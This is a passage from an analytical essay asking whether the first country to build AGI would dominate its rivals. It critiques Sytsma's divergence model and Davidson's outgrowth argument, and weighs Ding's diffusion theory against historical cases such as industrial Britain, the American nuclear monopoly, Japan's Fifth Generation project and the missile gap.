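The symbol μ also appears on the right side because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware and partly offsets the natural closing of the hardware gap. In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side (0.09) exceeds the right (0.02) and the lead still grows. In the scaling-wall example, μ is 0.01 and λh is −0.25, so the left side (0.0005) is less than the right (0.06) and the lead shrinks.

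| Sytsma's example | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 < 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: widens | 0.01 < 0.015: closes slowly |
| Flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: widens | 0.09 > 0.02: widens |

In the stable-gap example, the leader would pull away if it had enough chips and power. Because it doesn't, its lead slowly shrinks and would take about 32 years to halve.

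Hardware also affects how quickly the leader pulls ahead. With plentiful hardware, a leader about 10% ahead in technology and deployment would be 100 times as rich as its rival after four and a half years. With scarce hardware, a leader 10% ahead in technology and hardware would take about eighteen and a half years to get that far ahead. Four and a half years is hard to believe for any real economy. The model produces such a short time partly because a large gap is no easier for the follower to close, in proportion, than a small one. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would approach a very large but finite size.

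These results count against giving up factories to win at AI. When hardware is scarce in the flywheel example, the lead grows only if μ is above about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, this corresponds to spending roughly 3.6% of national income a year on AI hardware, whereas he puts world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of a percent. To make its early advantage last, a leader short of hardware would need chip plants, power stations and data centres, or foreign suppliers willing to provide them. Steel for a car plant does not raise μ unless the same suppliers also serve the power and chip industries.

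### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and simulated 20 years in each of 4,000 runs. In 20% to 24% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the two economies were on course to return to parity. The share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead grew, but it made an extreme gap within 20 years more likely.

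In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Sytsma counts these as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is self-reinforcing. After 20 years, though, the leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer than the follower, a smaller gap than that between many neighbouring countries today.

The gaps are also in income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if Americans became five times as rich as the Chinese, the American economy would be only about 25% larger than China's. A 100-fold gap would far outweigh any such difference in population. Sytsma calculates that a leader this far ahead, spending 10% of its income on hardware, would spend ten times the follower's annual output each year.

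To become 100 times as rich as an initially equal rival in 20 years, a country has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In a separate RAND growth model, which simulated 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster in a scenario meant to represent the arrival of AGI. A country with that boost for 20 years would end up about twice as rich as an otherwise identical country without it. The two models were built for different questions, but the growth gap in the 100-fold runs is far larger than ordinary estimates of faster growth would produce.

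Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by acting late. For each run that reached a 100-fold gap, he went back to when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower and tested two packages of changes to the model's values from then on. "Full-stack denial" stands for controls on advanced chips and on the supplies needed to build more capacity. "Ecosystem containment" stands for standards, procurement rules and similar measures that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

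Where AI progress did not feed on itself, medium denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of cases and strong denial in 93%. Where progress did feed on itself, they prevented it in only 6% and 12% of cases, and when strong denial failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Containment prevented at most 19% of these gaps without self-reinforcing progress and under 1% with it. Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because it barely lowers λx, which drives the explosion. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, so a λx of 0.25 only falls to 0.21 and the lead keeps growing. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing progress.

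The encouraging results rest on only about 80 runs. They also assume that the follower can restrict the leader's supply of goods such as chips or transformers, which is possible only if the follower or its allies make them. A follower could also try to close the hardware gap by building more itself, which would make λh more negative in the equations. Factories would help the follower with both approaches.

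### How far the inputs decide the result

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. The hardware-reinvestment loop accounted for 80 of the remaining 82. The deployment flywheel accounted for only two, because growing use of AI usually runs into a shortage of hardware.

Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. The lead must grow in all of these, whatever the other values are. When λx is positive and λz is negative, the right side of the flywheel condition is negative, and the left side never is. The condition for scarce hardware holds for the same reason, because μ is never large enough in his ranges to make λh + μ positive. So most of the runs diverge because of the range he chose for one quantity, λx.

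Across all 4,000 runs, 51% reached a 100-fold gap, but it is more informative to separate the runs by whether λx was positive, meaning that AI progress feeds on itself in the leader's favour. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% reached a 100-fold gap and about 56% were heading back to parity. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that λx is positive, and accepts everything else in the model, should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%.

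Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts, and that he chose wide ranges because the evidence is so thin. Most of the simulations end in divergence, but this mainly reflects how much of the range lies above zero. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence that divergence is likely.

Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from a series of estimates. He started from a finding that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, adding three times the old rate. He then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up never leaks to the follower. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives 0.53, which he rounded down. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with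 the leader, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would be positive.

This calculation also doesn't quite fit the equation. It has a leader with automated research pulling ahead at about 0.5 a year, regardless of how far ahead it already was. But λx multiplies the existing lead, so with a λx of 0.5, the leader pulls ahead at 0.5 a year only when it is already 2.7 times as advanced as the follower. Before that it pulls ahead more slowly, and afterwards increasingly fast. The model therefore turns a constant speed advantage into one that keeps growing. It also keeps λx constant for 20 years, as though research never got harder and the follower never automated its own.

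None of this shows that λx is negative. But even if AI is already speeding up AI research, λx is positive only if the leader keeps enough of the benefit. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument about gradual takeoffs because of this same point.

### If AI cannot replace everyone

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In his equation for labour, each unit of AI does the work of η people (η is between 1 and 16), however many units a country adds. This assumption goes beyond a definition of AGI that covers only mental work, so Sytsma in effect also assumes that the leader has capable robots.

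In an appendix, he lets AI and people be imperfect substitutes. Effective labour per person becomes

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

where a is the amount of AI labour per person and ε measures how easily AI can stand in for people. An ε of 1 brings back perfect substitution. As ε falls, additional AI adds less while human labour still matters. Suppose that AI does the equivalent of four workers' labour for each person. With perfect substitution, 1% more AI raises effective labour by 0.8%. With an ε of 0.5, it raises it by 0.67%. Gaps in AI then have less effect on income, and the loops that pass through income weaken.

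Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing and size of a decisive economic advantage but does not necessarily prevent one, because its dampening effect fades as AI takes over more of the work. This is correct if ε is positive. If ε is negative, people and AI are complements, and the dampening effect grows as a country uses more AI. With an ε of −1, effective labour can never exceed what the human workforce alone would supply in the original model, even with a billion AI workers. This would be the case if essential tasks, such as installing transformers or maintaining robots, still needed people. A leading country could then have far better AI than its rival but gain little more income from it.

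The model leaves out labour, trade in goods, sudden breakthroughs, and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It has only one kind of output, so it cannot show whether a dollar spent on a steel mill would have produced more growth if spent on a data centre.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson asks a similar question about shares of world output in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which examines whether the leading country could become dominant by growing, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

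His main argument assumes that AGI automates physical as well as mental work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, AIs and robots, which would produce more output and still more workers. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth so much.

If growth works this way, the larger of two economies increases its lead even without better technology. Suppose they start with 60% and 40% of world output, do not trade, and follow the equation Davidson uses for his charts. By the time the larger has doubled, the smaller has grown by only 50%. When the larger has grown tenfold, it is six times the size of the smaller, and when it has grown a hundredfold, about 51 times. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the larger would have stayed one and a half times the size of the smaller.

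Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI, and notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the American share to 73%, close to his figure of about 70%. He assumes a gain of this size from the comparison with Britain and doesn't derive it from his growth equation. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so his argument works better for an alliance than for one country.

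No country is self-sufficient. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson isn't persuaded that this dependence would stop a leader from dominating. If cutting off trade reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total, and with output doubling every year or faster, the loss might not last long. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

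Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the period since 1945. American firms would compete to sell their AI abroad, and buyers could take apart any chip or robot they could get. He tentatively thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The United States would have to forbid profitable sales and exclude friendly democracies. He thinks America and its allies would most likely do this together against authoritarian countries, by extending the existing controls on chips.

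Davidson argues that AGI would give the United States abundant mental labour, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials. Most of those are in other countries, which is one reason he expects technology to spread. For example, American AI might teach German workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country has a large lead in AI.

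If Davidson is right, a country with the best AI but few factories would have to either leave its AI underused or teach other countries to make the new machines. A larger manufacturing base at home would make it easier to keep the gains, so expecting AGI soon is a reason to value industry more. The country would not have to make everything itself, though, and some old plants might be useless for building robots. Davidson also thinks that China could pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-up.

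A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson gave too much weight to other countries copying the leader's technology. The commenter argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked or blockaded it. Whether a blockade would work, the commenter added, depends on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy. Human spies might well be too slow, but the German factory in Davidson's example gets its new technology directly from the leader's AI, which can teach as fast as it works.

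Davidson also considers a country becoming dominant by seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would have a far larger economy than any rival on the ground. He thinks space would let an already dominant country secure its position, but would make a country dominant only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

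### From income to power

Neither economist claims to show that the richer country could give orders to the poorer one. Sytsma says this depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) announced eight scenarios, of which Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three. In "The New '90s", AGI development is centralised and the United States benefits while others trail. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

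In each scenario, the researchers assume a way that AGI is developed and give reasons for the balance of power they think would follow. A scenario cannot show how likely that development or that balance of power is. RAND says the study is meant to stimulate policymakers' thinking and concentrates on the largest potential effects, which are "perhaps unlikely but significant". "Cold War 2" and "The Corked Bottle" are still useful against the claim that the first country to build AGI must dominate, because each describes a coherent way for AGI development to end without a dominant country.

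*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also examines how AGI might be converted into national power. According to CNAS (2026), the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received less rigorous attention than the possibility of achieving it. Stokes offers a framework of mechanisms by which either government might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. The framework doesn't predict a winner, and it allows for a country losing influence after AGI arrives.

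### Whether to race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take the value of being first as given and ask when two countries would race for it. In their game, exactly one country develops AGI and gets a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half and is unrelated to the x in Sytsma's equations. If either accelerates, both suffer a penalty c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

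From these assumptions they derive that each country will accelerate, whatever it expects the other to do, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 18. If c is 10, two countries at the baseline pace each expect 70. If only one accelerates, it expects 78 and its slower rival expects 42. Both therefore accelerate, and each expects 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is better for itself and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

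If c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 63, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it will suffer the harm anyway and accelerating improves its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation then depends on each country being able to check what the other is doing.

They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with a chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, earnings from ordinary AI in the meantime matter more. With the numbers above and a c of 10, suppose each country keeps to one pace. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable only if it earns each country at least 8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, the figure falls to about 0.9. In *Equilibrium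 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds further games in which risks accumulate, and he too finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

The gap between A and B, the advantage of being first, is an input to the game, so the result is not evidence that the advantage is large. A government that expects the first country to dominate will set A high and B low, and find that it should race. One that expects to copy the winner's AI, or to use it better, will set them close together. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second might even be better. They also acknowledge that they combine the rewards for developing AGI with the rewards for spreading it through an economy, though the two countries may pursue these separately.

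The game also leaves out factories. A country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk, and never has to choose between building a data centre and a steel mill. Even a government with good reason to race under these rules would have to find out separately whether spending on factories was slowing it down.

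## What earlier technological leads did for the countries that held them

Nobody can yet measure how much more the first country to build AGI would gain than the second, but earlier technologies give some idea of how much being first has helped. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the countries that rose were the ones that used new technologies most widely, whether or not they had invented them.

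### Leading industries or wide use

Ding was arguing against the theory that great powers rise by dominating new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who writes that such powers became hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the late eighteenth century. A country that dominates one can charge other countries high prices and spend the profits on further growth or on arms. A government that believes this theory will put its best scientists and much of its money into frontier research and try to keep discoveries from leaking abroad. The case for putting AGI first applies the same reasoning to AI.

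Ding thinks power comes instead from spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) list three features by which economists recognise such a technology. It keeps improving, it has many different uses in many industries, and its full benefits come only after other technologies have changed to suit it. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they only fasten things together.

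These technologies raise productivity slowly because they depend on other changes. Factories once ran all their machines from a single steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new layout. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. A country could therefore adopt electricity several years after others and still be the first to gain much from it.

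| Period | Industry that draws most attention | What Ding thinks mattered more | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery and mechanisation throughout the British economy | Britain, over France and the Netherlands |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Chemicals, in which Germany excelled | Machine tools and interchangeable parts in many American industries | United States, over Britain and Germany |
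| Third Industrial Revolution | Consumer electronics, in which Japan excelled | Computers throughout the American economy | United States, over Japan |

The American rise in the second period is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the inventor wins. Ding looked at steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries usually credited for that rise. American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations, according to a New Yorker article quoted by Princeton University Press. German chemists made many of the famous discoveries, but American firms used basic chemical processes in more industries.

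Ding explains these differences mainly by the supply of ordinary engineers. Britain had trade associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes that held night lectures. In the computer age, American universities produced large numbers of computer science graduates. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says Britain stayed more productive than its rivals because it adopted advances in iron and metalworking "at scale", which a few brilliant inventors could not have done. He also compared software-engineering skills with the spread of computers in a larger group of countries, not only the great powers.

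In all three cases, though, the winning country gained economic leadership. Britain remained rich and independent after the United States overtook it, and for decades it still ruled the largest empire in the world. Even if Ding is wrong and a country becomes the leading power by dominating a new industry, past leading powers fell far short of world domination as Bostrom defines it.

### Objections to Ding's account

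Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and he knew how each of them ended. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want him to specify in advance which schools and institutions will spread a technology well. Otherwise, he risks calling a country's institutions good simply because the technology spread there. Ding admits that he did not do this, and says that the institutions took different forms from one revolution to the next but served the same function.

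Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but is little help in predicting the future, since nobody can be sure which new technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Such a count might show that AI has many uses, but not how soon those uses will bring benefits. Drezner also says that politics is missing from the book. Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and the losers may try to stop it.

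David Kang argues more simply that Japan never overtook the United States because it had too few people. He puts their populations in the 1990s at 130 million and 350 million, so Japan would have needed nearly three times the American income per person to match the American economy in size. The American population was closer to 270 million, but Japan would still have needed about twice the income per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both. By his figures, Japan's income per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%.

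Those two figures can't both be right if they use the same prices. A country with half the people and 85% of the income per person would have an economy little more than 40% as large. The 71% figure reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s. Japan was therefore a weaker challenger than Ding suggests, and its failure to overtake the United States is weaker evidence about the spread of computers. The same problem affects his comparison with China, whose economy he puts at about 65% of America's. Adjusted for the cost of living, China's economy is already larger than America's.

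People who accept the theory also disagree about which country it favours. Ding said in his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), that China was far from being a science and technology superpower once its capacity to spread technology was taken into account. But the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and hospitals.

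### A strategy of diffusion

Most of RAND's paper on the right race sets out a national strategy for winning what it calls an "AI diffusion marathon". CNAS (2025) also says that the United States should act like a marathon runner, and that having models that beat Chinese ones on benchmarks will not be enough. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

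Ding's advice is mostly about people. He approves of the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories, as long as the government fully implements them. He thinks Washington worries too much about discoveries leaking to China. He also calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive, because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. Sumner's future-oriented nationalists would agree with him about the students but not about the leaks.

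This policy makes reaching the frontier first somewhat less urgent, but it doesn't justify spending on factories in general. A government that followed it would pay to train engineers and help existing plants use AI before it paid to reopen a steel mill. One country could still gain lasting dominance. In Sytsma's model, wide use helps a lead grow, so the country that used AI most widely could gain the kind of advantage that others expect from building AGI first.

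### General-purpose technologies in war

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes war through many separate applications and strengthens armed forces indirectly by making industry more productive. They also argue that its largest effects take decades to appear. They cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

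Electricity is the main example. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the French used searchlights to reveal the Prussians besieging Paris. Warships later used electric instruments to work out a target's range and electric circuits to fire all their guns at once. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet had this centralised firing. Radio then made it possible to coordinate distant ships and listen in on the enemy. According to one assessment, radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. None of these uses was decisive alone, and most would have been hard to foresee in the 1870s.

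Some scholars expect such technologies to even out military power, because private firms develop them and will sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe disagree, and expect an advantage for armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, during its war with Japan, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to make full use of them. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

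Russia was behind Britain in most things, so its trouble with electricity might only reflect general backwardness. To address this, Ding and Dafoe compare how the two countries adopted submarines, which were new at about the same time but had few uses. The check is sensible but still rests on two countries. If their argument is right, being first to AGI would be worth little to a country without the engineers, chips and power stations to use it. The country's industrial strength would have to be in the technology itself, so a car plant would help only if it preserved some of those suppliers or skills.

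### Industrial Britain

Nineteenth-century Britain better supports the view that the leader in AI would dominate. In the war of 1839–42, it defeated China, which had more than ten times as many people. British steamships, among them the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, destroyed war junks and towed sailing ships up rivers against the current. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men.

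This superiority lasted for most of a century. To match it, a state needed ironworks, railways, engineers and a government able to pay for them, as well as the weapon designs, as Ding's theory would predict. Japan managed it, but 37 years passed between the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when its government set out to modernise the country, and its victory over Russia in 1905.

Industry explains only part of Britain's power. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757, and the navy beat the French and Spanish at Trafalgar in 1805 with wooden sailing ships. Industry also didn't guarantee victory. In 1842, Afghan fighters destroyed a British army on its retreat from Kabul, and in 1879, a Zulu army overran a British camp at Isandlwana.

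Britain also had much less success against countries that could copy it. It forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned to run a cotton mill there, left for America in 1789 and was soon spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island. Germany and the United States eventually overtook Britain in steel. Britain needed France as an ally to defeat Russia in the Crimean War, and it could not control German unification, which changed the balance of power in Europe.

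The British case supports the dominance argument only if the country that comes second in AI would be as far behind as China was in 1839. A rival with its own AI companies is more like Germany. An intelligence explosion might soon make the gap as wide as the one between Britain and China, but even with research at ten times the normal pace, the leader would need a head start of more than five years to get 50 years ahead.

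### Whether a narrow win is worth much

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that early leads in electricity, cars and computers hardly changed the overall balance of power. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. Alexander expects AI to be similar in most scenarios. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, much as America's rivals had slightly less stealthy planes after America built the stealth bomber, and that country could steal the technology and catch up.

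In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader answered Alexander that these were races after all, and that the winners' advantages lasted for decades. The American lead in cars ran from about 1900 to the 1960s, which included both world wars, and the German army still relied heavily on horses in the second. Other readers replied that the United States had a larger industrial economy and more oil, so its cars were more a result of its strength than the cause. Alexander's claim that all developed countries end up with a technology is true, but a country could lose a war before it gets there.

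Copying is also harder than he suggests. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give aircraft engines and stealth fighters as examples of products with lasting barriers to entry. Chinese firms still trail the best engine makers despite government support, because research is expensive and much of the skill comes from long experience. A lead in advanced manufacturing can thus last after the designs are no longer secret. Even so, America's superior engines have not enabled it to dominate China.

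Alexander makes an exception for technologies that a country either has or lacks entirely, such as the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city. He allows that AI could be like this if it passed a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast, though he doubted that it would while computing power was the limiting resource. He complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers, but as a decisive one when someone proposes to slow down.

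### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, so these years are the closest test of what one state can do with a decisive weapon. Alexander writes that the brief monopoly was enough to win the Second World War, though Germany had surrendered before the first test and Japan was close to defeat. The two bombings and the Soviet declaration of war came within the same few days, so historians still disagree about how much each contributed to Japan's surrender.

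The American atomic monopoly was less formidable than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. None was ready to drop, because each had to be assembled first, which took a team of about 39 men two days. In 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry them. President Truman apparently did not learn the exact number of bombs until April 1947.

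In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They estimated that it could kill 2.7 million people, about a tenth as many as the Soviet Union had lost in the Second World War, and would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

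Politics limited the use of the bomb too. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war's end, and voters did not want another war. Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and regarded them as a last resort. Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

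The United States got little of what it wanted from the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Soviets also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1948 they blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by sending bombers to Britain, though these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended after eleven months, mainly because an airlift kept the city supplied. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from attacking the airlift or invading Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would have done either without it.

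Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. This did not shorten the American lead much. The first Soviet reactor started up four years and three weeks after the first American one, and the first Soviet bomb exploded four years and six weeks after the first American test. Soviet scientists knew from the stolen design what would work, but they still needed an industry to make the bomb. The project had trouble finding enough uranium and had to build reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium. It still finished well before 1953, the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

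The United States kept its lead in the number of nuclear weapons long after it lost its monopoly on them. In 1950, it had about 300 to the Soviet Union's five or so. This advantage did not win even a regional war, because American leaders chose not to use the bombs in Korea, where fighting began that year, and accepted a stalemate.

A supporter of the dominance argument can point out that the leader in AI might be less constrained than Truman was. The leader might be readier to use a superintelligence because it might disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people. Unlike an atomic bomb, it could also help to make more weapons. But China can destroy an American city, which the Soviet Union could not yet do in Truman's time.

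### If AGI could do the adopting

Wei and Solingen, in the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI might be different from all of these technologies because it could replace workers so quickly that it spreads mainly by copying itself. This would undermine the most important point in Ding's argument, that technologies spread slowly because a country has to train large numbers of engineers to use them. If AGI could do an engineer's mental work, its owner could have millions more engineers as soon as it had the chips to run them. The country that invented AGI would then probably also adopt it fastest.

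Electrification was delayed by the need to train engineers, but it also required power stations, better machine tools, and factories laid out for machines with their own motors. AGI might design all of these in days, but people or robots would still have to build them, and an owner with a working factory might not want to tear it down.

Computers are a partial precedent, because engineers have used them for decades to design better computers. Yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Because people remained essential at every stage, this delay is weak evidence about a machine that could replace them. No earlier technology could do the whole job of the people who had to adopt it, so the historical record can't show how fast AGI would spread.

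If AGI did remove the shortage of engineers, it would do so both for the country that invented it and for any rival that bought access to it or stole it. Britain could not stop one man from memorizing the design of a cotton mill and taking it to America. He still had to train his American workers himself, whereas a stolen AGI could train a rival's workers.

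## How well people have foreseen which technologies would matter

Drezner's objection to Ding's theory, that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, applies to AGI too. A government that moves money from factories to AI is acting on a forecast. Sceptics often answer that people are bad at foreseeing which technologies will transform the world, and that biotechnology, batteries or something else could matter as much as AGI. These two claims partly undercut each other, because if nobody can tell which technologies will transform the world, nobody can know that batteries will.

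### Japan's computers and Soviet missiles

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason. The machines would have many processors working in parallel and would use Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed about 100 young engineers. Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. A group of American companies set up a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme that was to include self-steering tanks.

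In June 1992, as the Fifth Generation project ended, the Japanese government offered its software free to anyone, including foreigners. A New York Times report from that week, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The industry had changed direction since 1982, so Japan's habit of sticking to a long-term plan had become a handicap. Treleaven was more positive in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He admired how the planners had gathered experts and built a consensus, and thought the plan was still as relevant as in 1982.

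Japan's planners were right, about forty years early, that intelligent machines would be very important and would need parallel processing. But they funded machines that followed programmers' rules, whereas today's AI learns from data and runs on chips descended from those in video-game machines. The Americans who feared the project were also wrong, because they expected it to succeed.

American intelligence agencies overestimated a rival more seriously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces their estimates. In December 1957, the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, they expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and later decided that even this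 was somewhat high. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put it at about 50, partly because Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The United States had at least as many of these missiles as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

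The analysts understood the Soviet missile itself well because they had followed its test flights. In a note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, wrote that they stood on "reasonably firm ground" in judging its performance. The evidence on the number of missiles was so thin that he would have preferred to give no estimate. The analysts had assumed that a country able to build missiles quickly would do so, but Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. In April 1960, an interagency group of analysts reported that the only working launch site was the test range, but the official estimate did not fall until the following year.

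Several groups and leaders also had reasons to prefer a high estimate of Soviet missiles. It helped the Air Force argue for money and the Democrats campaign in 1960, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Until January 1960, the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public compared this with how many the United States planned to build.

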